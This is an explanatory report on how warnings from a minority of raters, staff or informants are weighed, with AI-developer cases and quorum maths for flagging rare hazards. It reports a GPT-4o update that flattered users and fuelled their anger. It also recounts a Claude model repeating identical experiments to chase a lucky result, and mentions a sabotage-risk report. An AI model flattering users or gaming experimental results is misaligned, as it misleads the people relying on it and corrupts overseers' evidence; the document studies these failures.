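The SEC's whistleblower awards show what useful informants tend to know. Of the 47 people who received one in 2024, 27 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 had contributed to an investigation already under way, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). About 62% were insiders, such as employees. Thirty-seven awards were based on first-hand knowledge, and only four were based purely on the person's own analysis. Like a chemist on a panel of ordinary raters, most of these people were right because they had information that others lacked. These figures cover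 only successful tips, however, so we can't tell from them how often insiders are wrong.

### What employers find when they investigate

Data from companies' internal hotlines come closer to showing how often reports are correct, because somebody usually investigates them. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The data come from customers of NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. The median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations it reached a conclusion on, and half of the organisations had rates between 28% and 62%.

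NAVEX's substantiation rate is much higher than the 1.9% of lone mammogram flags that led to a cancer diagnosis. It is also a looser measure, since it counts partly correct allegations as substantiated and leaves out cases closed for lack of information. Suppose an organisation receives 100 allegations, closes 30 for lack of information and upholds 31 of the other 70. Its substantiation rate is 44%, but it has confirmed only 31% of the allegations it received.

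The rate varies widely by subject:

| Subject of the report | Share substantiated in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Misuse of the organisation's assets | 74% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Reports of an imminent threat are the most alarming kind, and investigators confirm them more often than any other. This is evidence against assuming that an allegation is false because it is extreme. However, it is probably easier to establish whether somebody made a threat than to prove discrimination or retaliation, which depend on a manager's motives. Only 7% of people who reported an imminent threat were anonymous, so investigators could usually go back to them with questions.

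Organisations substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters may have weaker evidence, or their cases may be harder to investigate, since at the median organisation only 31% of them returned to the system after filing. If 55 of every 100 reports are anonymous, the median share, these rates imply about 19 correct anonymous reports and 22 correct named ones, so ignoring anonymous reports would miss nearly half of the correct ones.

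In all these figures, the organisation that decides whether a report is right may also be the one accused. Soltes writes in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that agencies including the SEC set up their own hotlines because they were concerned that companies' systems might fail to detect misconduct or respond to it. He adds that little is broadly known about how well company hotlines work.

### Do companies with more reports have more trouble?

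Researchers can avoid relying on the employer's own verdict by looking at what happens to the company later. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. If most reports identified problems that management then ignored, companies with more reports should face more lawsuits.

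Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that when a company's use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

Stubben and Welch conclude that many reports are a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, not that the company has more problems. That is plausible, but well-run companies might have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits without one causing the other. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable. The result doesn't show what share of reports were correct, but it does make a low count look less reassuring. NAVEX Global (2018) describes executives whose stated goal was to have no reports. A company can achieve that by not telling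 anyone about the hotline.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) compared US companies that employees had accused of wrongdoing with similar companies. Misreporting fell significantly at the accused companies, and the effect lasted at least two years. This suggests that some of the allegations were about real misconduct, since a company with honest accounts has little misreporting to reduce, although an innocent company might also become more cautious after an accusation.

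Studies of known frauds can show how much other monitors miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. A system without employee reports would lose its largest single source, though most frauds surfaced in other ways. But the sample leaves out accusations that led nowhere, so we can't use it to estimate how often employees' reports are correct. It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

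### A formal right to disagree

Boisjoly disagreed with a technical judgment rather than accusing anybody of fraud, and hotlines are badly suited to such disagreements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a separate procedure for them. An employee who disagrees with an agency decision can file a "differing professional opinion", normally after discussing the matter with a supervisor. The agency appoints a panel, usually of three people, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top executive.

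Michael Peck, a former lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in July 2013. Geologists had discovered another fault close to the plant. Peck argued that an earthquake there could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should not run until its owner showed that the equipment would withstand the shaking. The reviewers disagreed, mainly because the owner had already analysed the effects of a stronger earthquake on a different fault. The agency rejected Peck's appeal in 2014.

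Peck's case number, DPO-2013-002, marks it as only the second filing that year, at an agency with nearly 4,000 staff. With so few filings, a success rate would be very uncertain. It would also be hard to say what counts as success, because the agency's verdicts measure how often dissenters persuade its managers, which may differ from how often they are right. Peck lost, but part of the dispute was about which earthquake analysis the licence required, and an earthquake strong enough to test the plant may not come in its lifetime.

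Another weakness in the procedure's design is that the manager who decides may run the office whose decision is in dispute. Letting the employee propose a panel member reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. But the dissenter does get a written answer with reasons. If new evidence about the fault appears, someone can reread Peck's argument and the panel's reply, much as drug regulators return to old reports of side effects.

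### What retaliation does to the data

After Boisjoly testified about the launch, colleagues shunned him, and he left the company. In Dyck, Morse and Zingales's sample, 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. These are the employees' own accounts, but other employees who hear them will reasonably expect similar treatment if they speak up.

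The personal risk of reporting may improve the quality of the reports that arrive, since people will take it only if they are sure, but it also prevents other reports from being made. Suppose employees notice 1,000 worrying things, of which 100 are real hazards and 900 are harmless. The next table gives three invented outcomes.

| Situation | Real hazards reported | Harmless matters reported | Precision | Real hazards missed |
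|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 80 | 270 | 23% | 20 |
| Retaliation deters people who are unsure | 40 | 40 | 50% | 60 |
| Retaliation deters people whose reports threaten someone powerful | 20 | 200 | 9% | 80 |

When retaliation deters people who are unsure, precision more than doubles, but the number of missed hazards triples. A manager who looks only at the reports received would think the system had improved. If people with serious and accurate accusations have the most to fear, more hazards are missed and precision falls, because trivial complaints keep arriving while the important ones stop.

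Real data don't show which pattern is more common. Anonymous reports are substantiated less often, which could be because people report weaker suspicions when it is safer to do so, or because anonymous cases are harder to investigate. Counting missed hazards would require another way of finding them, such as auditing randomly chosen projects.

Reports of retaliation are hard to interpret. Employers upheld 16% of them in 2025, the lowest rate for any subject that NAVEX tracks. The low rate may mean that employees often mistake an ordinary bad review for retaliation, but employers also have a reason not to find against themselves. NAVEX (2025) found that organisations based in Europe upheld 32% of retaliation reports in 2024, compared with 17% in North America. European managers may retaliate more openly, but the gap could just as easily come from different laws and standards of proof.

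Contracts can silence people as well. In 2024 a division of J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million after the SEC charged it with using settlement agreements to impede hundreds of clients from reporting possible violations. A low number of complaints from those clients would have been very weak evidence that few of them had grounds to complain.

### Do rewards help?

Rewards can offset the harm people risk by speaking up. The best evidence for this in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study comes from healthcare, where the government is often the customer. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, and the number of cases is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that financial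 rewards lead to reports that people would not otherwise make.

A reward can also attract weak reports. In the invented example without retaliation, suppose a reward raises reports of real hazards from 80 to 95 and reports of harmless matters from 270 to 600. Precision falls from 23% to 14%, while missed hazards fall from 20 to 5. This is an improvement if finding 15 more hazards justifies the work of checking 345 more reports.

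The SEC tries to limit weak reports by paying only for tips that succeed. Someone with documents that prove a large fraud can hope for 10–30% of the money collected, while someone with a vague suspicion can expect almost nothing. This encourages people to send good evidence but does little to deter weak tips, because sending one takes little effort and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million award is worth $100 on average. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in 2025.

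The $60 million awarded in 2025 averages about $4,000 per tip across the 15,000 tips from everyone except the two heaviest filers. Few employees would risk a well-paid job for that unless they had unusually strong evidence or cared about more than the money. If an AI developer paid raters a similar bonus for each confirmed hazard, raters who lose nothing by being wrong would have a reason to flag everything, so the developer would need to measure their false alarms too.

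### Channels for AI workers

AI workers can take some complaints to the SEC, for example if a company misleads investors about the safety of its products. But a model can be dangerous even if nobody has broken a financial law, and newer laws deal with that case more directly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or managers with the power to act. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that an activity poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with more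 than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The act protects employees even if they turn out to be wrong, which matters for warnings about events that may never happen. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who rates answers and is the only one to give a 10 would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but mainly when they report a violation of the law.

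The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are, which should make anonymous reports easier to follow up. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, so it could protect an outside rater whom SB 53 does not cover. A rater who thinks a model is dangerous would still have to connect that danger to a breach of the AI Act.

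The United States has no equivalent federal law. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning in October 2026 for Congress to pass an AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

SB 53 and the EU directive try to make reporting safer rather than reward it. This should reduce missed hazards but may also bring in weaker reports. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised, combined information about employees' reports every year from January 2027. A count alone will be hard to interpret, since few reports could mean that the models are safe or that employees don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

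## How have AI developers handled warnings from a minority of staff and testers?

The best evidence about warnings inside AI companies comes from the companies' own accounts, an outside review and court filings, because California won't publish its first summary of employees' reports until 2027. This evidence covers only a few cases, most of which became public because a company got something wrong or chose to publish its data. These cases are not enough to estimate how often a worried minority is right, but they show what companies did when a few people were worried and other evidence looked good.

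### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt "slightly off"

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it gave answers that pleased users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before releasing a model update. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said its behaviour felt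 slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but decided to release it.

The testers' warning was vague. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report what share of testers objected, so "some" might mean two out of five or two out of fifty.

The good results from OpenAI's evaluations and A/B test were weaker evidence than they seemed. None of the evaluations it ran before launches tracked sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass them as easily as any other. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believes they favoured agreeable answers. Its A/B tests count the same ratings, so a model that has learned to please users will probably do well in them.

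The testers' warnings may have been weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt the same way about the others. If they complained about 90% of bad updates and 45% of good ones, a complaint would only double the odds that an update was bad. A specific complaint, such as "it agrees with everything I tell it", would have been more useful because a colleague could have tested it in an afternoon.

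OpenAI presents the decision as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it, but the company could also have spent a few days asking the testers what felt off and looking for examples.

OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call." It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase with volunteers before some launches, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It did not set a minimum number of testers who must raise concerns, so someone still has to decide how many vague complaints are enough to block a launch.

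### Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has published figures from two staff surveys that asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. In both, a minority gave a worrying answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy called for extra precautions once a model could fully automate such a job. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show it was below this threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

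The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks) could let it replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not chosen "unlikely". It said it did so because several of them had given other answers that didn't seem to fit, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

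Checking answers that contradict each other is good practice, and Anthropic published the original answers in the same document as its conclusion. It also described the case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as its policy would require if the model were above the threshold.

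However, people who answered "unlikely" could also have misunderstood the question. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. There would have been just as much reason to question anyone who reported a very large gain but thought replacement unlikely.

### Why questioning only the alarmed lowers the count

Following up only with people who gave one particular answer biases a survey even if nobody feels pressure to change their answer. Suppose 20 employees each have a settled opinion on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but one in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Suppose also that a follow-up conversation always reveals the person's real opinion. The next table shows how many "yes" answers the survey would count.

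| Employees who really think the model has crossed the threshold | First count | After questioning only those who said yes | After questioning everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

In the second row, four of the five worried employees say "yes" and one says "no" by mistake. Three of the other 15 say "yes" by mistake. Questioning the seven who said "yes" corrects those three mistakes, but the worried employee who said "no" is never questioned. The count falls from seven to four, when the right number is five.

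One-sided follow-up can improve an estimate, as it does when it changes the count from seven to four and the true number is five. But it can only lower the count, so in the third row it turns a correct count into a wrong one. In the first row it gives exactly the right answer only because nobody there is really worried, and whether anyone was worried is what the survey was supposed to find out.

People can also change their minds when someone asks them to think again. Suppose each of the 11 Anthropic employees who answered "unlikely" had a 10% chance of becoming more worried in a follow-up conversation and changing their answer. There would be a 69% chance that at least one of them did so, in which case Anthropic could not have reported 0 of 16. Anthropic could have tested for this by asking some of the 11 the same questions, ideally through someone who didn't know their first answers.

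### What METR criticised

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed that argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and graded each of its own objections. It called an issue "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, and "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the main conclusion.

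METR rated the selective follow-up as a minor problem. It was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. METR may have rated the problem too leniently, because the bias in the table doesn't depend on pressure.

METR also rated the small sample as a minor problem. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of the whole staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic didn't choose the sample at random. It chose to include people in general research and infrastructure roles instead of concentrating on the heaviest users. This avoids a sample of people whose work is unusually easy to automate, but some participants may have known too little about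 the model to judge it. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the limits of a model they had not used much.

The coarse answer options were a significant problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would tick the same box. If all 16 people had ticked it, their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to almost 50%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

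METR also thought the survey's wording might discourage alarming answers. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording problem as minor and recommended more neutral language.

Anthropic also told METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and rated this as significant. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one never gave a direct answer. METR left this objection out of a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to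 correct the report.

The one missing answer out of 16 came from one of the five people who had been worried at first, so the follow-up left a fifth of the worrying answers unresolved.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. This included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research in the months since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. Evidence from after the release can support Anthropic's conclusion, but the company did not have it when it decided to release the model.

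Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, so the review was not fully independent. The company made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

### The survey about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on a similar survey of 18 staff about a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. This time it published the initial answers without following up on them.

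| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it had at least an even chance within three months | 3 | 4 |
| People Anthropic contacted afterwards | The 5 above | None |

Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would lower the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. That is plausible, but a dialogue with only the worried employees could not have raised them. METR had sent Anthropic a list of objections two weeks before the company published these results. Anthropic doesn't explain why it skipped the dialogue, so we can't tell whether METR's criticism influenced the decision.

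The survey also mattered less than before because Anthropic had by then changed its policy. The new threshold was a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model could replace an entry-level researcher without doing either. The five worrying answers were therefore less serious than they would have been under the February policy, but the survey no longer measured the threshold directly.

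Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold mainly because of its staff's daily experience with the model. The official in charge of the safety policy talked to employees, watched how their research was going, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, and gave some examples of the model's failures. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial, and the user found four factual errors in it even after asking the model to check the facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

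These failures are good evidence that the model was unreliable to work with, but weaker evidence about the worried minority's claim, because Anthropic chose examples that illustrated the model's limits, and entry-level researchers make mistakes too.

The two surveys may also have been too small to show whether concern had grown. Initially, 31% of respondents gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6 and 28% about Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview was far more capable. With so few answers, chance alone could have hidden a real increase. The two groups may also have included different people, or staff may have started to expect more of a replacement.

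Anthropic surveyed 18 employees on whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and published the split. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of scaffolding work. If the first employee was certain and the 13 others put the chance at zero, the average estimate for that three-month period would be about 17%, which a majority vote would have hidden.

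The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

In the most serious case, the warning was about a user, not a model. Authorities say that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

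OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the standard for a referral, so OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. The police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

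Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. These reports don't include how many employees wanted to call the police, so we don't know whether they were a minority.

The parties also dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation by people who were at the school that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies this. He says that the investigators and the legal department report to him, that the head of the public relations team had no part in the decision, and that public relations was not a factor. The case resembles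 the Challenger launch if the allegation is true, because managers there overruled the people who had examined the evidence. If Kwon is right, the reviewers may instead have applied a rule that was too strict.

OpenAI has since relaxed that rule. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow OpenAI to refer users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in their conversations. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

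A looser rule will also send more harmless people to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people talk about violence for fictional, historical and political reasons. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts, 20 of which belong to people planning an attack. Under a strict rule, they might refer 50 accounts to the police and catch five of the planners. Under a looser one, they might refer 1,000 and catch 15. They would find ten more planners but also report 940 more harmless people. A behavioural expert's review harms the user much less than a police referral, so its threshold can be lower.

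Real figures are scarce. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. We can't calculate precision or the number of missed threats without knowing how many accounts OpenAI reviewed or what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

OpenAI may have adopted the looser referral criteria before the shooting. If it did, a second look at old cases might have led it to refer this account in time. In her letter, written about two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary said that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that, according to the minister, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to review previously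 flagged cases under the new criteria. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

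## When should an extreme judgment be trimmed, and when escalated?

A developer that decides how to treat lone alarming ratings before one arrives will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome one. The rule can allow the developer to both trim a rating and investigate it.

To both trim and escalate extreme judgments, the developer keeps every raw rating, with the rater's identity and any comment. From these, the developer computes a robust centre, such as the median, and an alarm score, which estimates how much harm a review would prevent.

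Many projects compute only a combined label. In the last labelling stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, three workers labelled each item and the majority decided. A senior researcher settled only the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) on which all three workers disagreed. If two workers passed an item and the third saw a danger, the item passed without further review.

### When a review is worth its cost

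The threshold for reviewing a drug report, p > c / H, took for granted that a review recognises every real hazard. If reviewers recognise only a share *s* of them, the developer should escalate when

p > c / (sH)

If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as spending the effort on a review, and reviewers catch 80% of hazards, a flag is worth reviewing when the risk of a hazard is above 1 / (0.8 × 100) = 1.25%. The lone flag that raised the estimated risk to 2.6% should therefore be reviewed, but not the one from the more careless panel, at 0.16%. If reviewers catch only 40% of hazards, the threshold doubles to 2.5%, so fewer flags are worth reviewing.

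Doctors face a similar choice between waiting, testing and treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

For a developer, treating without testing means blocking an answer without review. Suppose blocking a harmless answer causes a loss of 20, and blocking a hazardous one prevents all of its harm. Without reviewers, the developer should block when the expected harm from allowing the answer, 100p, is greater than the expected loss from blocking it, 20(1 − p). This happens when the risk is above 16.7%. (*The threshold model revisited* sets out the medical version of this calculation.) With reviewers, the developer can send the answer for review instead, for an expected loss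 of 1 for the review plus 20p for the hazards reviewers miss. This is a smaller loss than blocking until the risk reaches 47.5%, provided reviewers never uphold a false alarm. A single flag will rarely raise the risk that high, so it should usually lead to a review or no action.

### How much work lone flags create

If ten raters read each of 100,000 harmless answers and any flag triggers a review, the number of needless reviews is

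100,000 × (1 − (1 − f)¹⁰)

where *f* is the false-alarm rate. At 0.1%, this is about 1,000 reviews. At 2%, it is about 18,300.

If there are also 100 hazardous answers, and each rater has a 20% chance of spotting any one of them, at least one rater will flag about 89 and reviewers will recognise about 71. At 100 each, those catches are worth about 7,100. With the careful raters, the reviews cost about 1,100, less than a sixth of that value. With the careless raters, the same catches cost about 18,400, so the developer would do better to ignore lone flags or require a second one.

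Reviewing this many flags can take a lot of expert time. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific answers, specialists spent an average of 1.47 hours on each answer, plus 0.62 hours on each round of quality assurance. At that pace, with one round each, the careful panel's flags would take about 2,300 hours, a little over one person's working year, and the careless panel's about 38,000 hours, or more than 20 years. The specialists were checking whether each answer would work in practice, which takes longer than the first look that would dismiss many false alarms. Even so, a developer with a careless panel should probably spend money on training raters before hiring more reviewers.

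### How many flags to require

A quorum rule acts once a set number or share of people agree. A majority vote is the special case in which the share is one half. Max Wolf, Ralf Kurvers, Jens Krause and others found in a 2013 paper that a group can improve on both its members' detection rate and their false-alarm rate if the quorum lies between those two rates. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) builds on that paper.

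As a panel grows, the share of raters who flag a harmless answer settles near the false-alarm rate, and the share who flag a hazard settles near the detection rate. If those rates are 2% and 20%, a quorum of 10% will separate hazards from harmless answers almost perfectly once the panel is large enough. A majority rule would still miss nearly all the hazards.

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested quorums on 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. The average radiologist caught 76.2% of cancers and wrongly recalled 33.6% of healthy women. Five radiologists with a well-chosen quorum caught 86.1% of cancers at about the same false-alarm rate. With a higher quorum, they could instead cut false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as one radiologist. The gains levelled off at about nine readers.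 These radiologists were accurate enough for a majority vote to work too, which won't be true of raters who each spot one hazard in five.

The best quorum for a small panel depends on its size and on the harm at stake. If *k* of *n* independent raters flag an answer, the likelihood ratio is

(d / f)^k × ((1 − d) / (1 − f))^(n − k)

where *d* is the detection rate. The next table gives the smallest number of flags that takes the risk above the review threshold. It assumes a detection rate of 20%, a false-alarm rate of 2%, one hazard per 1,000 answers and reviewers who catch 80% of hazards.

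| Harm from a missed hazard, in reviews | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The number of flags needed to justify a review rises with panel size because larger panels produce more false alarms. Fifty raters will produce an average of one false flag on every harmless answer, so a single flag from such a panel is no reason for concern. The number falls as the potential harm increases because a smaller risk then justifies a review. Some animals appear to follow a similar rule. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* notes that when a few members of a group react to a possible predator, the whole group may flee, since fleeing needlessly is much less harmful than being eaten.

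The developer should count severity only once, though. If it tells raters that a missed hazard would be terrible, they will flag more readily, which will raise both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate, and so the right quorum too. Marshall and colleagues found that quorums below one half suit cases where hazards are rare or false alarms do a lot of harm, because sensible individuals then raise an alarm only when they are fairly sure. A developer that wants to adjust for severity could therefore ask raters to apply one fixed standard and change only the quorum.

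These numbers assume independent raters, so flags from people who conferred, or from similar language models, should count as fewer.

### Hazards that most raters can't recognise

A quorum can also miss a real hazard. If only 5% of raters know enough to recognize the hazard, a randomly chosen panel of five will include none of them 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a panel of ten will include none 60% of the time. The developer would need 59 raters to be 95% sure of including one. With that many raters, the quorum in the table would be at least six flags, and the three or so raters who recognized the hazard would be too few to meet it.

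The quorum should therefore count only the raters who could have recognised the hazard. If one chemist and nine non-chemists read an answer about chemistry, the effective panel size is one. Assigning a chemist to every such answer is also much cheaper than recruiting 59 people at random.

Recent research on panel size mostly concerns a different problem, how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated one model that matched people's labels and another with random errors added, then varied the number of items and the number of raters per item. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the models apart on at least one measure of performance, but almost always with more than ten raters per item rather than the usual three to five.

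Those simulations treated every rating as independent, but one strict person may rate hundreds of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tracked who gave each rating. With 1,000 ratings of the DICES conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure that compares the full spread of labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that results can be more repeatable with as many as 100 ratings per item than with fewer.

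A study of translation quality, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The choice of measure may explain much of the conflict. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more items to check whether a model matches the majority, and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

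Rating many different items matters even more when searching for rare hazards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is hazardous and each rater spots 20% of hazards. With 1,000 ratings, the chance of flagging a real hazard is 18% if each rating goes to a different answer and about 9% if ten people rate each of 100 answers. It falls to 1% if 100 people rate each of ten answers, because so few answers will almost never include a hazard. The developer can start with one or two raters per answer and add more where somebody objects. Wolf and colleagues suggest a similar approach for mammograms, where two readers look first and a larger group reviews the scan only if they disagree.

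### What a good review requires

The reviewer should first judge the answer without knowing how anyone else rated it. For example, in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts judged each output without seeing the agent's identity, the automated scores or each other's verdict, and they marked uncertain cases for a third expert.

Breast screening provides some evidence that hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader helps. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a comparison in which a third reader settled disagreements. Screening found 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women when the first decision was hidden and 6.3 when it wasn't, and slightly fewer women were recalled when it was hidden (2.2% against 2.3%). But the third readers made their decisions retrospectively, and nobody tested whether these differences could be due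 to chance. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, European guidelines don't recommend for or against hiding the first decision.

A reviewer who judges an AI answer without seeing the rater's comment may miss an obscure hazard that only the comment reveals. To avoid this, the reviewer can record one verdict before reading the comment and another after. If the comment changes the reviewer's mind, the developer has learned that the hazard is hard to see and that the other raters' failure to flag it was weak evidence of safety.

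The reviewer also needs knowledge that the panel lacked, but even experts can be wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Reviewers should therefore write down their reasons, so others can tell whether two experts disagree about the facts or about the standard.

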